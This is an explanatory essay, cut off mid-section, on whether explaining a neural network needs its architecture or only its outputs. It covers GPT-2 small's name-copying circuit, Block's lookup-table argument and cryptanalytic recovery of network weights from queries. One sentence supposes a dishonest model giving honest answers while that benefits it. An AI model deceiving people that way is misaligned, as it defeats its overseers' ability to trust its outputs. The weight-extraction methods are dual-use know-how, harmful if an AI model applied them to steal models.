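# Whether explaining a neural network's behaviour requires studying its architecture as well as its outputs

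## What the question asks and how a transformer works

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers set by an automatic training process. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a score to every possible next piece of text. Nearly all language models now use a design called the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. Researchers can try to explain such a model from outside, by recording what it returns for each input, or from inside, by examining how its designers built it and what it computes on the way to an answer. They disagree about when studying a model from outside is enough, and about whether a good inside explanation has to mention the design or only what the model learned in training.

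Researchers have studied both the outputs and the internal parts of GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. After the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it favours "Mary" as the next word. We can explain this by a pattern in its answers: when a sentence names two people and then repeats one of them as the giver, GPT-2 small prefers the other as the receiver. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested 100,000 such sentences in *Interpretability in the Wild*, and the model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of them. We can also explain the answer by the model's parts. Wang and colleagues traced it to 26 attention heads, components that copy information from one word's position to another. Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use that signal to make a last group of heads attend less to "John" and copy the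 remaining name to the output.

Both explanations hold for ordinary sentences. When Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect (0.4%). Wang and colleagues thought of this test because they knew that the heads rely mainly on repetition, but they concede that someone could have found the weakness without knowing this, given enough effort.

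Neither explanation gives any reason to expect the result that Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) report in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. They varied the object being handed over, and GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of the prompts about "the keys" but only 7.5% of the rest. They counted any first word other than the expected name as a failure, not only "John". Across five random samples of prompts, the failure rate for keys ranged from 75% to 93.3%. They also found a feature, meaning a direction in the model's internal activity that a person can name, that was active almost only on the keys prompts. An automatic labeller had tied it to cryptographic keys. If this feature alone caused the failures, removing it should have raised accuracy on those prompts, but accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. The cause could still be spread over several features or be in an earlier layer.

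### Terms

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The text a model returns and, where the developer gives access, its logits: the scores for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) | "Mary", or all 50,257 scores |
| Architecture | The form of a network that designers fix before training: which operations it has, how many, and how they connect | 12 layers with 12 attention heads each |
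| Weights | The numbers that training sets within the architecture | About 124 million numbers, the same for every prompt |
| Activations | The intermediate values a network computes for one particular input | The values for this one sentence about Mary and John |
| Learned mechanism | The algorithm that the trained weights carry out within the architecture | Detect the repeated name, avoid it, copy the other |

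Architecture and learned mechanism are easy to confuse because both are inside the network. OpenAI's designers gave GPT-2 small 144 attention heads, but nobody specified that any of them should detect repeated names. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) likewise distinguish what programmers specify in advance, such as the number of layers, the units in each layer and the connections between them, from the structure that emerges in training. The weights typically start out random, as Trott explains in *How a model got its weights*, and training then adjusts them to improve the model's predictions. The model's strategy develops through that process, and its developers do not know it in advance.

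Output-only (or black-box) analysis uses only a network's inputs and outputs, while internal (or white-box) analysis uses its weights or activations. Internal analysis is also architecture-aware when its steps depend on particular parts of the design. For example, Wang and colleagues followed signals from one attention head to another, which can't be done in a network without heads. In one analysis, Moghadasi and Ghaderi instead fed 768 internal numbers per prompt into an ordinary statistical classifier and predicted failures well (0.929 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This required access to the network's internals but hardly any knowledge of how they fit together, so an internal method can succeed without showing that studying the architecture helps.

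### One token's path through GPT-2 small

The model first splits its text into tokens. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens for GPT-2 small and a maximum input of 1,024 tokens. The sentence about Mary and John has fourteen tokens. The last token, "to", is the one to track because the model predicts the next word from that position.

GPT-2 small looks up "to" in a learned table E, which holds 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and adds another 768 numbers that encode the position:

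x₀ = E[token] + P[position]

This vector then goes through twelve layers. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, and each block adds its result to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. Before each block, layer normalisation (LN below) rescales the vector to a standard size.

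In the attention part, every head multiplies each token's normalised vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. With the fourteen tokens stacked as rows, these form the matrices Q, K and V, and the head computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, with d = 64

The product QKᵀ holds a score for every pair of tokens: the query of one multiplied, number by number, with the key of the other and summed. Division by √d, here 8, keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax function then turns each row of scores s into positive weights that add up to 1:

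softmax(s)ᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

In GPT-2 small, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. The final "to" therefore has fourteen weights, and the head's result there is the weighted average of fourteen value vectors. In the heads that copy the name in the opening example, Wang and colleagues measured an average weight of 0.59 on the right name, so on average more than half of what such a head adds to the final position comes from "Mary".

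The twelve heads of a layer run in parallel, each with its own matrices, an arrangement that *Machine Learning* (2025) describes as multi-head attention. Textbooks usually join the heads' results end to end and multiply them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this equals giving each head its own output matrix W_O and adding up the results:

x ← x + Σₕ headₕ(LN(x)) W_Oʰ

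It is a small piece of algebra, but it is what lets a researcher ask how much one head contributed.

Next comes the MLP block:

x ← x + GELU(LN(x)W₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

W₁ widens the vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers, according to the configuration in *package kaun*, an OCaml neural-network library. GELU is a smooth function that lets large positive numbers through and pushes negative ones towards zero; the original transformer used a plain cut-off at zero. W₂ brings the result back to 768 numbers. The block processes each token separately, so at "to" it can use information from "Mary" only if attention has already moved it there. GPT-2 small could no longer do the task when every MLP block after the first layer was knocked out, but Wang and colleagues left the role of these blocks largely unexplained.

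After twelve layers the vector is the sum of the original embedding and 24 additions. The model normalises it once more and compares it with every row of the table E, which GPT-2 small uses a second time here:

logits = LN(x₁₂)Eᵀ

A softmax converts these 50,257 logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 between the logits of the right and wrong names. Since exp(3.56) is about 35, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

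These steps make up one forward pass, which ends in probabilities. To get text, software either takes the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The right name had an average probability of 49%, with most of the rest going to words that are neither name. A user who draws a single word at random would see the right name about half the time, even though the model ranks it above the wrong name in 99.3% of cases. How much researchers can learn from outputs alone therefore depends heavily on whether they have the logits or just the text.

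To produce longer text, the software appends the chosen token to the input and runs the model again with the same weights. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe this loop as the ordinary way such models write. A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, uses only this loop. Suppose a user asks a larger model for 17 × 24, and it writes "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68" before "408". By the time it produces "408", both partial products are in its input, and attention heads can copy from them just as they copy from "Mary". Each pass has a fixed number of layers, so writing out steps lets the model use more passes before it answers. The software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The text and the weights fully determine these keys and values, but someone reading the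 text cannot see all the information they contain.

### Predicting, explaining and ruling out

People who ask for an explanation of a model may want different things. Some want to predict what the model will do. A record of its outputs on similar inputs is good evidence for this, and the test is whether the predictions come true on new cases. The 99.3% figure is an excellent guide to further sentences from the same templates, but it can mislead for sentences that only seem similar, as the extra mention of Mary showed.

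Others want to know why the behaviour occurs. A correlation can't establish this, so researchers have to change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes with it. Those who study only outputs can do this by changing the prompt. Adding a second "Mary" can show that repetition matters, but not which part of the model responds to it. To test their account, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside their circuit (a set of components that together carry out one identifiable task) with its average activity, and the circuit alone kept 87% of the difference in score between the two names. But when they searched for heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original difference of 3.56, so the explanation is good but incomplete. A "why" question can also be about how training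 produced the mechanism. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* treats the time span of an explanation as one of four axes along which such accounts differ.

A regulator or a safety team may want assurance that a model will never do a certain thing, even on inputs nobody has tried. This is harder to establish, because nobody can test every input. GPT-2 small alone accepts more than 10⁶⁵ different inputs of fourteen tokens. For reasons like this, Kästner and Crook argue that testing needs to be supplemented with knowledge of how the system works. They cite CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a label reading "phone" stuck to it. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem, but it became easy to understand once researchers discovered neurons in CLIP that respond both to images and to written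 words. The example supports the modest claim that knowledge of a model's internals can help testers decide where to look. Ruling out a behaviour altogether would require an account of everything in the model that could produce it, and the account of GPT-2 small is far from that complete. On sentences with a second "Mary", some heads gave weight to the repeated name in a way that the original analysis had not covered.

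### Three answers

One answer to the question is that studying a network's inputs and outputs carefully enough can explain everything worth explaining about its behaviour. Few people defend quite this view. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) comes close, arguing that prompting a model and observing the response is a scientific method, but it calls this method complementary to the study of internals.

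A second position is that explanation requires studying the internals, but the architecture is incidental. Kästner and Crook say they are interested in the learned structure, not the architecture that programmers specified. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between the function a system serves, the solution it has found, and how weights and units implement that solution. Someone who thinks the architecture is incidental would look for the explanation in the solution, which a network built differently might share. Some findings fit this view because they can be stated without mentioning heads or layers. For example, Anthropic reports that when its model Claude is asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness activate each time.

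The remaining answer is that the architecture itself is needed. Elhage and colleagues found that they had to reverse-engineer the transformer quite differently from an earlier vision network because of many details of the transformer's design. Similarly, the method in *Circuit Tracing*, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues devised and then applied to a version of Claude, starts by replacing the MLP blocks with a component that is easier to read. Researchers may need to know a network's parts to reach a finding that doesn't mention them, and some of the disagreement is about whether this counts as needing the architecture to explain the behaviour.

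A network's architecture alone cannot explain its behaviour. GPT-2 small has the same architecture before and after training, but before training it predicts no better than chance. Millière and Buckner describe how further training on human ratings can make a model more helpful or less offensive without changing its architecture. The same kind of mechanism can also appear in different layers of similar models. A user called submarat trained *gpt2-small-fineweb-edu-10b*, a model of GPT-2 small's size and almost identical design, on different text, and reports an induction head (one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it) in layer 11. Wang and colleagues found strong induction heads in layers 5 and 6 of OpenAI's model. This comparison proves little about the cause, because the layer 11 result comes from one user's model card and the two models have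 slightly different activation functions. But it illustrates why anyone who thinks the architecture is necessary has to mean the architecture together with a particular set of trained weights.

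## Philosophical arguments over whether behaviour is enough

Philosophers debated whether behaviour is enough long before transformers existed. They mostly asked whether a machine is intelligent, not why it gives a particular answer, but both questions depend on whether two systems could behave alike for different reasons. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block gave the best-known argument that they could. He defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it.

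### A machine that stores every conversation

Block starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Human judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to keywords such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore replaces the test with a more demanding standard, under which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that someone could define "sensible" without relying on a judge.

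Block then describes a machine that meets this standard. Two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. He imagines a very large team going through them all and recording those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can go on like this for an hour whatever the judge types, but in his view it has the intelligence of a toaster, because its programmers thought of every reply. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves onto the other's board, so that we can't judge from his brilliant moves how well he plays.

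Block thinks an intelligent system could work differently from people. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose minds use quite different methods, for example to draw inferences. He says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His argument excludes only one kind of process, so someone can accept it and still think that most facts about a system's construction are irrelevant.

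### What a limit on size changes

An obvious objection is that nobody could build such a table. Block himself calculates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This is a fair answer to anyone who defines intelligence as a capacity for sensible behaviour, but it leaves open what to conclude about machines that people can build.

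Block also suggests that a smaller table, combined with tricks like Weizenbaum's, might do as well as an ordinary person, who gets bored and misreads questions. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) rejects this suggestion on the grounds that the table has to be exhaustive and can't depend on a vaguely imagined set of tricks. That seems right, because a small table with tricks isn't a counterexample until someone shows that it would reply sensibly to everything, and nobody has.

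Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, concedes that Block's machine is possible in principle but argues that behaviour can still show that a real machine works differently. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which a questioner becomes almost certain of a claim by asking questions that the answerer can't anticipate. Suppose a machine has stored good replies to half of all possible questions, and the judge picks questions at random. The chance that it has a reply to each of twenty questions is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. To do much better, it would have to store replies to nearly all the questions, and the number of replies to store grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) calculates how long a test such a machine could physically pass, first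 from the age of the universe and then, more strictly, from the time that communication takes.

Block had anticipated this reply too. He argues that anyone who says the machine mustn't be exponentially large has already put a condition on what happens inside it. Shieber accepts that some such condition is necessary. He thinks passing the test, together with a very weak assumption about what is physically possible, is good evidence that a machine meets it. He claims only that Block's argument fails to show that the test is insufficient for intelligence, not that passing it is enough.

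For a neural network we can set the limit much lower. GPT-2 small's weights take up about 4 × 10⁹ bits at 32 bits each, whereas a table with a single yes-or-no answer for every possible input of fourteen tokens would need more than 10⁶⁵ bits. GPT-2 small therefore doesn't look up a separate stored answer for each of these inputs. This defence of behavioural testing does rely on a fact about architecture, since the architecture determines the number of weights. But it requires knowing very little about the architecture, because a network with as many weights and completely different connections would face the same limit.

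Block's argument still leaves open the possibility that a network has memorised some of its answers. Researchers often test models on thousands of questions, and a network can easily store thousands of answers. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part I*, Millière and Buckner (2024) cite experiments in which deep networks learned the right answers to millions of examples whose labels were random, so there was no rule to discover. They propose that researchers treat "this model is just Block's machine" as a null hypothesis and look for evidence against it. They think such evidence exists, because language models also combine patterns from their training data in new ways. But developers train these models on much of the internet, including many published tests. This undermines Shieber's reasoning, which requires questions that the machine couldn't have prepared for. In *Part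 II* (2024), Millière and Buckner cite evidence that GPT-4 did much worse than reported on programming-contest problems that were missing from its training data.

New questions can often expose memorisation without anyone looking inside the network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. If training continues long enough, its performance on new examples can improve sharply, sometimes to near perfection, while measures of its internal complexity fall. The early and late versions have the same architecture and look the same on the training examples, but their performance on new examples distinguishes them.

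### Functionalism and behaviourism

The Martian example suggests an argument for ignoring structure. If very different structures can perform the same function, a possibility philosophers call multiple realizability, then the function may explain the behaviour and the structure may be a mere detail. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor used multiple realizability to argue that pain can't be one kind of brain state, since an animal with a very different brain could also be in pain. The same reasoning applies to neural networks, because researchers have trained networks that compute the same function in two different ways.

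Whether this supports studying only outputs depends on what "function" means. Behaviourists mean the relation between inputs and outputs, while functionalists mean the causal roles of internal states: what causes each state, how it affects other states, and what behaviour it leads to. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* describes the simplest version of functionalism, in which a mental state is a state in a machine table. For each state and input, the table lists what the machine does and which state it enters next.

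A lamp with one button can work by switching between two states. When it is off, a press turns it on, and when it is on, a press turns it off. Engineers could build this lamp from relays or from transistors, and a functionalist would regard both versions as the same kind of machine. Another lamp might count presses in a cycle of four, turning on at the first and third and off at the second and fourth. Nobody could tell it from the other two just by pressing the buttons, so a behaviourist has to treat all three alike. A functionalist can say that the counting lamp works differently because it has four states instead of two.

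Multiple realizability is therefore a good reason to ignore whether a machine uses relays or transistors, but not to ignore its internal states. It supports the view that a network's internals matter to an explanation and its architecture is incidental. For GPT-2 small, it suggests that an explanation should describe the steps the network takes but needn't mention that attention heads carry them out.

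Even this conclusion has limits. GPT-2 small and a short program that finds the giver in a sentence and prints the other name will both nearly always pick "Mary" in the ordinary sentences. After an extra mention of Mary, the program will still pick "Mary", but GPT-2 small often won't. To explain this difference, we need to know the steps each system actually takes. Different architectures could also behave the same way on the inputs researchers tried and differ on others.

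Block also has doubts about functionalism. He describes a computer that tracks every particle in your body and calculates what your fingers would type. It doesn't need a larger table for a longer conversation, so a limit on size wouldn't exclude it. Block is still inclined to say it isn't intelligent, but this case is much less clear than the table. A functionalist can reply that the simulation has states that correspond to your mental states and affect one another in the same way. Block made a similar claim about a computer that simulates a person's psychological mechanisms, but he told Shieber in 2002 that this claim goes too far.

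### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining an information-processing system. Zhonghao He, Jascha Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate the levels with a cash register and argue that researchers should study neural networks at all three. The last column of the table below applies the levels to the sentence about Mary and John.

| Level | Question | Cash register | GPT-2 small |
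|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system do? | It adds prices | It prefers the name of the receiver |
| Algorithmic | Which steps and representations does it use? | It adds decimal digits from the right and carries | It detects the repeated name, avoids it and copies the other |
| Implementation | Which components carry out the steps? | Gears or silicon circuits | 26 attention heads |

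Architecture seems to belong at the lowest level, where He et al. put questions about individual layers, units and attention heads. They describe the algorithmic level as a way to study how a system does a task without committing to one implementation. But they also point out that the levels constrain one another, so knowing what a system consists of narrows down the algorithms it could be running. For example, we can rule out any algorithm in which an MLP block fetches "Mary" from an earlier position without looking at the weights. The architecture still leaves many algorithms possible.

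An attention head also may not be "implementation" in the sense that a gear is. GPT-2 small can run on many kinds of chip and, apart from rounding, returns the same scores on each. Attention is therefore an algorithm relative to the chip, with several possible implementations, but it is part of the machinery relative to the task of choosing a name. Whether architecture counts as implementation depends on which behaviour we are explaining, so we can't dismiss it as "mere implementation".

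He and colleagues warn against assuming that a complete description of the lowest level would be enough to explain behaviour. Neuroscientists have mapped all the neurons and connections of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, but the map alone didn't explain the worm's behaviour. He and colleagues also think that interpretability researchers have neglected the computational level, which researchers usually study through behaviour. We can't tell whether a mechanism explains a behaviour until we have described the behaviour accurately.

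### Tests made for children

In 2023 a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck published a study of GPT-4 known as "Sparks". They gave the model tasks in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology, and concluded that it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of artificial general intelligence. They based their tests on psychological research and asked for unusual combinations of skills, partly so that the model couldn't repeat answers from its training data.

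Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, objects to the inference from these results. In a false-belief test, a child has to work out where someone will look for cookies that were moved while that person was away. When a child passes, we conclude that the child is reasoning about what the other person believes. We don't seriously consider that the child is a clever mimic, because we know from evolutionary biology and brain studies that children's brains resemble those of adults, who do reason this way. Similar knowledge supports conclusions about crows that bend a piece of straw to get food out of a bottle. We have no such knowledge about a language model, which has no brain and learned from a vast amount of internet text. Grzankowski allows that a model might be intelligent in an alien way, but thinks showing this would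 require different tests.

In the second part of their survey, Millière and Buckner make a related point about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on false-belief tasks. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the tasks that shouldn't matter to anyone who understands beliefs, and language models did much worse. Ullman's result supports Grzankowski's suspicion about tests designed for people, but it is still a behavioural result, because he exposed the weakness of the original tests by asking better questions.

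This is the basis of the best defence of behavioural testing, and Grzankowski himself supplies the classic example. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Investigators tested him with and without a crowd, with and without blinders, and with questioners who did or didn't know the answer. His success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer, so they could conclude, without examining his brain, that he must have been reacting to unintended cues. A defender of behavioural tests can say that researchers should respond to a misleading test by designing a better-controlled one, and that every rival explanation that matters in practice should eventually make a difference to behaviour.

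Shieber compares having a cold with being fluent in Italian. Someone can fake a cold, because the symptoms can be present without their hidden cause, but nobody can fake fluency by speaking perfect Italian for an hour, because speaking it that well is being fluent. Much of what users want from a language model is like fluency. If a model reliably translates new texts, there is little sense in asking whether it can really translate. Whether a model is honest is more like whether someone has a cold, since a dishonest model could give honest answers while it benefited from doing so. Outputs alone are therefore stronger evidence about abilities like translation than about traits like honesty.

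Grzankowski's objection still has some force after this defence. The people who tested Clever Hans had to think of the right alternative explanation, and background knowledge reduces the number of alternatives to consider. With a language model, we have less idea of what to rule out.

Grzankowski also thinks that some alternatives have nothing to do with inflexible behaviour. In an example he takes from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps a cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the castaways' messages and starts to answer in their place. The octopus isn't using a lookup table, but according to Grzankowski, what the messages mean doesn't explain its replies. He uses Fred Dretske's account of representation to say what would be missing. On that account, an internal state represents something if it reliably occurs when that thing is present and the system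 has come to use it for that reason. An engineer arranged this in a thermostat, and learning could have done so in a trained network. Grzankowski therefore recommends studying the internals, but the learned representations he wants to find there could in principle exist in many architectures. He admits that Dretske's account is controversial, and someone who rejects it needn't agree that the octopus lacks anything.

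### Is architecture the wrong place to look?

A low-level description of a system doesn't settle what it can do when its parts are organised in the right way. Some people argue that language models can't reason because they only multiply matrices or only predict the next token, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. A piano is a collection of hammers that strike strings, but it can still produce harmony, and we could describe a brain just as dismissively as a collection of neurons firing.

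Millière and Buckner accept the argument only if someone can show that a system of the kind described is inherently incapable of the ability in question. An architecture with a fixed number of steps, for example, might have limits that no training could remove. The redescription fallacy is a mistake about what follows from a design, so it doesn't show that the design is irrelevant. One of Millière and Buckner's own examples suggests that design can help explain behaviour. GPT-3 receives "940" as a single token but "941" as two, "9" and "41", and they think quirks like this go a long way towards explaining why language models can struggle with arithmetic on long numbers. Tokenisation happens before the network starts, so it is not strictly part of the architecture, but developers fix both before training.

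Kästner and Crook look beyond behaviour because they want what philosophers of science call a mechanistic explanation, which identifies the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. This differs from explaining an event as an instance of a general law, as when we say that GPT-2 small chose "Mary" because it usually chooses the receiver. They count as parts whatever structures perform a function in the trained system. These may be circuits or patterns spread over many neurons, and they needn't match any unit the designers specified, so researchers have to discover them, as biologists discover the working parts of an organism.

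This is convincing as an account of what the finished explanation should contain, but less so as a claim about how to find it. Millière and Buckner use James Woodward's definition of causation, a standard one in this field, under which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed. To apply this definition to a network, researchers have to know what the other variables are and how they connect, which they learn from the architecture. Finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. If you throw block letters into a pond, someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of the word. To test whether a network does use some information, researchers need to know where that information could travel next.

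In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues explain a language model's behaviour from its training task, predicting the next word in internet text, without examining the inside of the network. They argue that a system trained this way should do best when the right answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood ought to be irrelevant, such as decoding a cipher. He and colleagues cite this work as an example of explanation at Marr's computational level. The explanation doesn't refer to heads or layers, so if it is correct, it should apply to other architectures that learn the same task.

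Beckmann and Queloz warn that knowing which task a model learns reveals little about how the model performs it. This is a good reply to people who infer from next-token prediction that models only copy superficial word statistics. It is a weaker objection to McCoy and colleagues, who use the task to predict which answers will be wrong without assuming a particular mechanism. Still, the task alone can't explain grokking, in which a network goes from failing on new examples to succeeding while the training task stays the same.

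Marco Baroni, a linguist who studies neural networks, gives architecture a larger role. In his view, an untrained architecture is already a theory of what can be learned, because its design makes some patterns easier to learn than others. A network's architecture would thus play a role similar to the innate "universal grammar" that Noam Chomsky proposed children have, which limits which languages people could have (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). This view addresses why training produced a particular mechanism and not another, which a description of the learned mechanism does not explain.

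Such a theory is hard to test, as the history of the SCAN benchmark shows. In SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Baroni introduced in 2018, a network learns to turn commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as JUMP JUMP, and is then tested on new combinations of familiar words. The first networks did much worse on these than on their training data. This seemed to fit Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 objection that neural networks lack the kind of structured representations that thought requires. But Millière and Buckner report that many transformers have since done well or even perfectly on SCAN and similar tests. Some researchers achieved this by modifying the architecture, which supports Baroni's view, and others by changing the training data. In 2023 Lake and Baroni got a standard transformer to generalise systematically by training it on a stream of related artificial tasks.

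A network's failure after one kind of training is weak evidence about what its architecture can learn. To test an architecture as a theory, researchers have to vary the architecture while keeping the data and training procedure fixed. Even then, a difference they find may disappear under another training procedure.

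## What can be learned from outputs alone

Mathematicians have proved that, for some kinds of neural network, two networks that return the same output for every possible input almost always have the same number of layers, the same number of neurons in each layer and essentially the same weights. Someone who knew all the outputs of such a network could therefore almost always work out its architecture without looking inside. Arguments against judging a system by its behaviour assume that two systems can behave alike but work differently, which almost never happens with these networks.

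### When the function fixes the network

Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, proved this for networks in which every neuron applies tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called a threshold or bias. Fefferman and Markel sketch the proof in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*. If the input to tanh is allowed to be a complex number, the function goes to infinity at evenly spaced points called poles. A neuron in the first layer therefore has a regular row of poles, whose spacing and position give its weight and threshold, apart from the sign. A neuron in the next layer has infinitely many poles crowded around each pole of the neurons that feed it. Each further layer adds another level of crowding, so the number of levels gives the network's depth. The number of separate rows gives the number of neurons in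 a layer.

Fefferman and Markel's theorem excludes some special cases. If all the weights are zero, the output is constant, so we can't infer the network's size from it. If two neurons in a layer have the same incoming weights and threshold, the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights, so we can't work out the individual values. The theorem therefore requires that no weight or threshold is zero, that no two thresholds in a layer have the same absolute value, and that certain ratios of weights aren't simple fractions. Weights chosen at random would almost certainly meet these conditions. Even then, we can reorder the neurons in a layer without changing the output, or reverse the signs of everything going into and out of a neuron, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x).

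Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, later settled the question for tanh networks in general, which Fefferman had left open. They also explain why the answer depends on the function that the neurons apply. Take a neuron that returns 0 for inputs below 0, returns 1 for inputs above 1, and leaves anything in between unchanged. If we call this function c, then

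c(t) = ½c(2t) + ½c(2t − 1)

for every t. We can therefore replace one neuron with two, then replace one of those with two more, and so on forever, without changing a single output. Nobody could count the neurons in such a network from outside. So we need to know something about how a network is built before we can say whether its outputs reveal the rest.

These theorems also compare only networks of the same type. An ordinary computer program could compute the same function as a tanh network without contradicting Fefferman's proof.

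### Reading a ReLU network from its kinks

Fefferman's proof requires outputs for complex-number inputs, which no actual system accepts. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) gives a procedure that needs only ordinary queries. It works for networks whose neurons use the ReLU function, max(0, x), which is flat for negative inputs and rises in a straight line for positive ones. The network's output is therefore made of straight pieces, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off.

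Suppose a hidden network has one input, one layer of ReLU neurons and one output, and we don't know how many neurons it has. We query it and get

f(0) = 0, f(0.5) = 0, f(2) = 2, f(2.5) = 3, f(4) = 5, f(5) = 6.

Neighbouring pairs of queries give the straight lines 0, 2x − 2 and x + 1, in that order. The first two lines meet in a kink at x = 1, where the slope rises by 2, and the last two meet in a kink at x = 3, where it falls by 1. If more queries reveal no other kinks, the network has two neurons, which switch at 1 and 3.

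We still have to find out on which side of its kink each neuron is active. If either or both were active on the left, the slope to the left of both kinks would be −2, 1 or −1. It is 0, so both are active on the right, and

f(x) = 2 ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 3).

From six numbers and the assumption that there are no more kinks, we have recovered the network except for the order of its neurons and the scale of each neuron's weights. We can double a neuron's incoming weight and threshold and halve its outgoing weight without changing the output, since 2 ReLU(x − 1) = ReLU(2x − 2). Every hidden neuron in a deeper network can be rescaled in the same way.

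With two inputs, x and y, the kinks form lines, and their shape reveals the layers. Suppose the first layer computes a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(y), and a neuron in the second layer computes ReLU(a + b − 1). This neuron switches where a + b = 1. Where x < 0, a is zero, so the switching line is horizontal at y = 1. At x = 0 it turns and runs diagonally down to (1, 0), where it turns straight down. It bends where it crosses the lines x = 0 and y = 0, which are the switching lines of the first-layer neurons. The angle of the bend reveals a weight. If the second-layer neuron computed ReLU(2a + b − 1) instead, the diagonal would be twice as steep.

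Rolnick and Körding proved that, for nearly all ReLU networks that meet their assumptions, each neuron's layer can be worked out from the network's outputs alone. Each neuron switches on or off along a boundary in the input space. When two boundaries cross, the one that bends belongs to the deeper neuron, and if neither bends, both neurons are in the same layer. Their algorithm looks for kinks in the output along long random lines through the input space and locates each one by repeated queries. It then checks whether the boundary through each kink stays straight far away. Boundaries that stay straight belong to first-layer neurons, and the algorithm follows the others from bend to bend to recover the deeper layers.

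The procedure can't recover a neuron that has no detectable effect on the output. In the example with two inputs, if the second-layer neuron were the only route to the output, the output would be zero everywhere below and to the left of its switching line. No query there could reveal the kinks at x = 0 and y = 0. Rolnick and Körding assume that such cases don't occur, and that the boundaries of any two connected neurons cross somewhere. If a neuron is never active at the same time as one that feeds it, the weight between them can change slightly without affecting any output, so no method could recover that weight from outputs.

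### How far recovery has got

In tests on small networks, Rolnick and Körding's algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. Cryptographers then took up the problem because a neural network resembles a cipher. Both alternate simple linear and non-linear steps, and the network's secret weights correspond to the cipher's secret key. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that earlier attacks of this kind had recovered neurons' weights only in networks of at most three layers.

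Nearly all of these attacks took the numbers of layers and neurons as given. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, recovered these numbers too. They guess that a layer has one neuron, then two, and so on, and run part of the attack under each guess. When the guess is too high, the weights they recover for the next layer end in zeros, one for each neuron that doesn't exist. The table shows three of their results. The largest of the three networks classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images.

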